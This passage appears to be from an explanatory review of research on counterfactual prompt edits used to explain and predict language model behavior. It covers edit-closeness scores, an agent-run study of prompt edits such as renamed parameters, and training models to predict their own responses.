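If a model makes five edits and three fall inside the parts marked as evidence, the score is 0.6. Averaged over three types of prompt, the largest models scored between 0.50 and 0.59, and the smallest between 0.26 and 0.34. The largest models therefore placed a greater share of their edits inside the evidence, although roughly half still fell outside it.

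These scores are hard to judge without knowing how much of the text people had marked. If they had marked 30% of the words, a model that edited words at random would score about 0.3, much like the smallest models. Edits also score well if they match what people consider evidence, but such edits may not reveal what determined the model's classification. If a model classified a review as negative because it mentioned a certain director, the most informative edit would change the director's name, but that edit would count as a mistake because people would not have marked the name as evidence.

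One prompt asked the model to list the words that had decided its answer and then change as few of them as possible. Of the three prompts, it produced the closest edits in 15 of 20 comparisons and also the highest ESMP in 15. According to the paper, the trade-off was that these edits reversed the model's answer less often. But in its detailed results, they reversed the answer more often than the simplest prompt's edits did in 11 of the 20 comparisons.

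For film reviews, this prompt's effect on the success rate depended on the model. Closeness runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the text is unchanged. Qwen 32B's closeness rose from 0.74 to 0.90, and its success rate fell from 92% to 82%. Llama 8B's closeness rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but its success rate also rose, from 80% to 94%. So a model can change fewer words and succeed more often if it chooses the right ones.

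### Finding causes by experiment

Open-ended requests often have no fixed set of answers and no obvious distance function. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts. They had an AI agent edit each prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect many new responses and measure how often the behavior still occurred.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which didn't change how the program worked, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

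This small edit is informative because everything else stayed the same. The researchers removed from their evaluation any edits that changed several things at once, because such edits can't show which change mattered. Mayne, Kang and colleagues instead wanted test cases with more than one change, which can test whether an observer understands how causes combine. Karvonen and colleagues did not measure the size of their edits, so their results don't show whether smaller ones were more informative.

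They turned the edits into questions about whether a particular change would affect the behavior. The right answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. This leaves out the cases in between, which could easily include a change just large enough to switch a model's answer, because near the boundary a model may give either answer.

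The researchers first gave the questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, along with the original conversation. In some trials, Claude could use one of three tools that describe the activity inside the explained model. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools often showed that the explained model represented both the edited detail and the behavior, but hardly ever that one caused the other. Among the edits that changed the behavior, one tool's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

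Training models on questions about their own behavior worked better. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and both became considerably better at predicting the effects of edits they had not seen, including edits to prompts from a different source. They ended up about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8. This result supports the suggestion by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues that models would need new kinds of training to predict themselves well.

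The training doesn't seem to have worked by giving models access to their own inner workings. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about each other, each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did find an advantage of a few percentage points for self-explanation, but they tested written explanations by models with no special training. An advantage that small might not show up in a comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models answering yes-or-no questions.

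Answering "yes" or "no" about a proposed edit is also easier than coming up with the right one. Karvonen and colleagues separately trained models to explain their behavior in their own words, including which changes to the prompt would have prevented it. These explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong observers, because the stated counterfactuals were specific, confident and often wrong.
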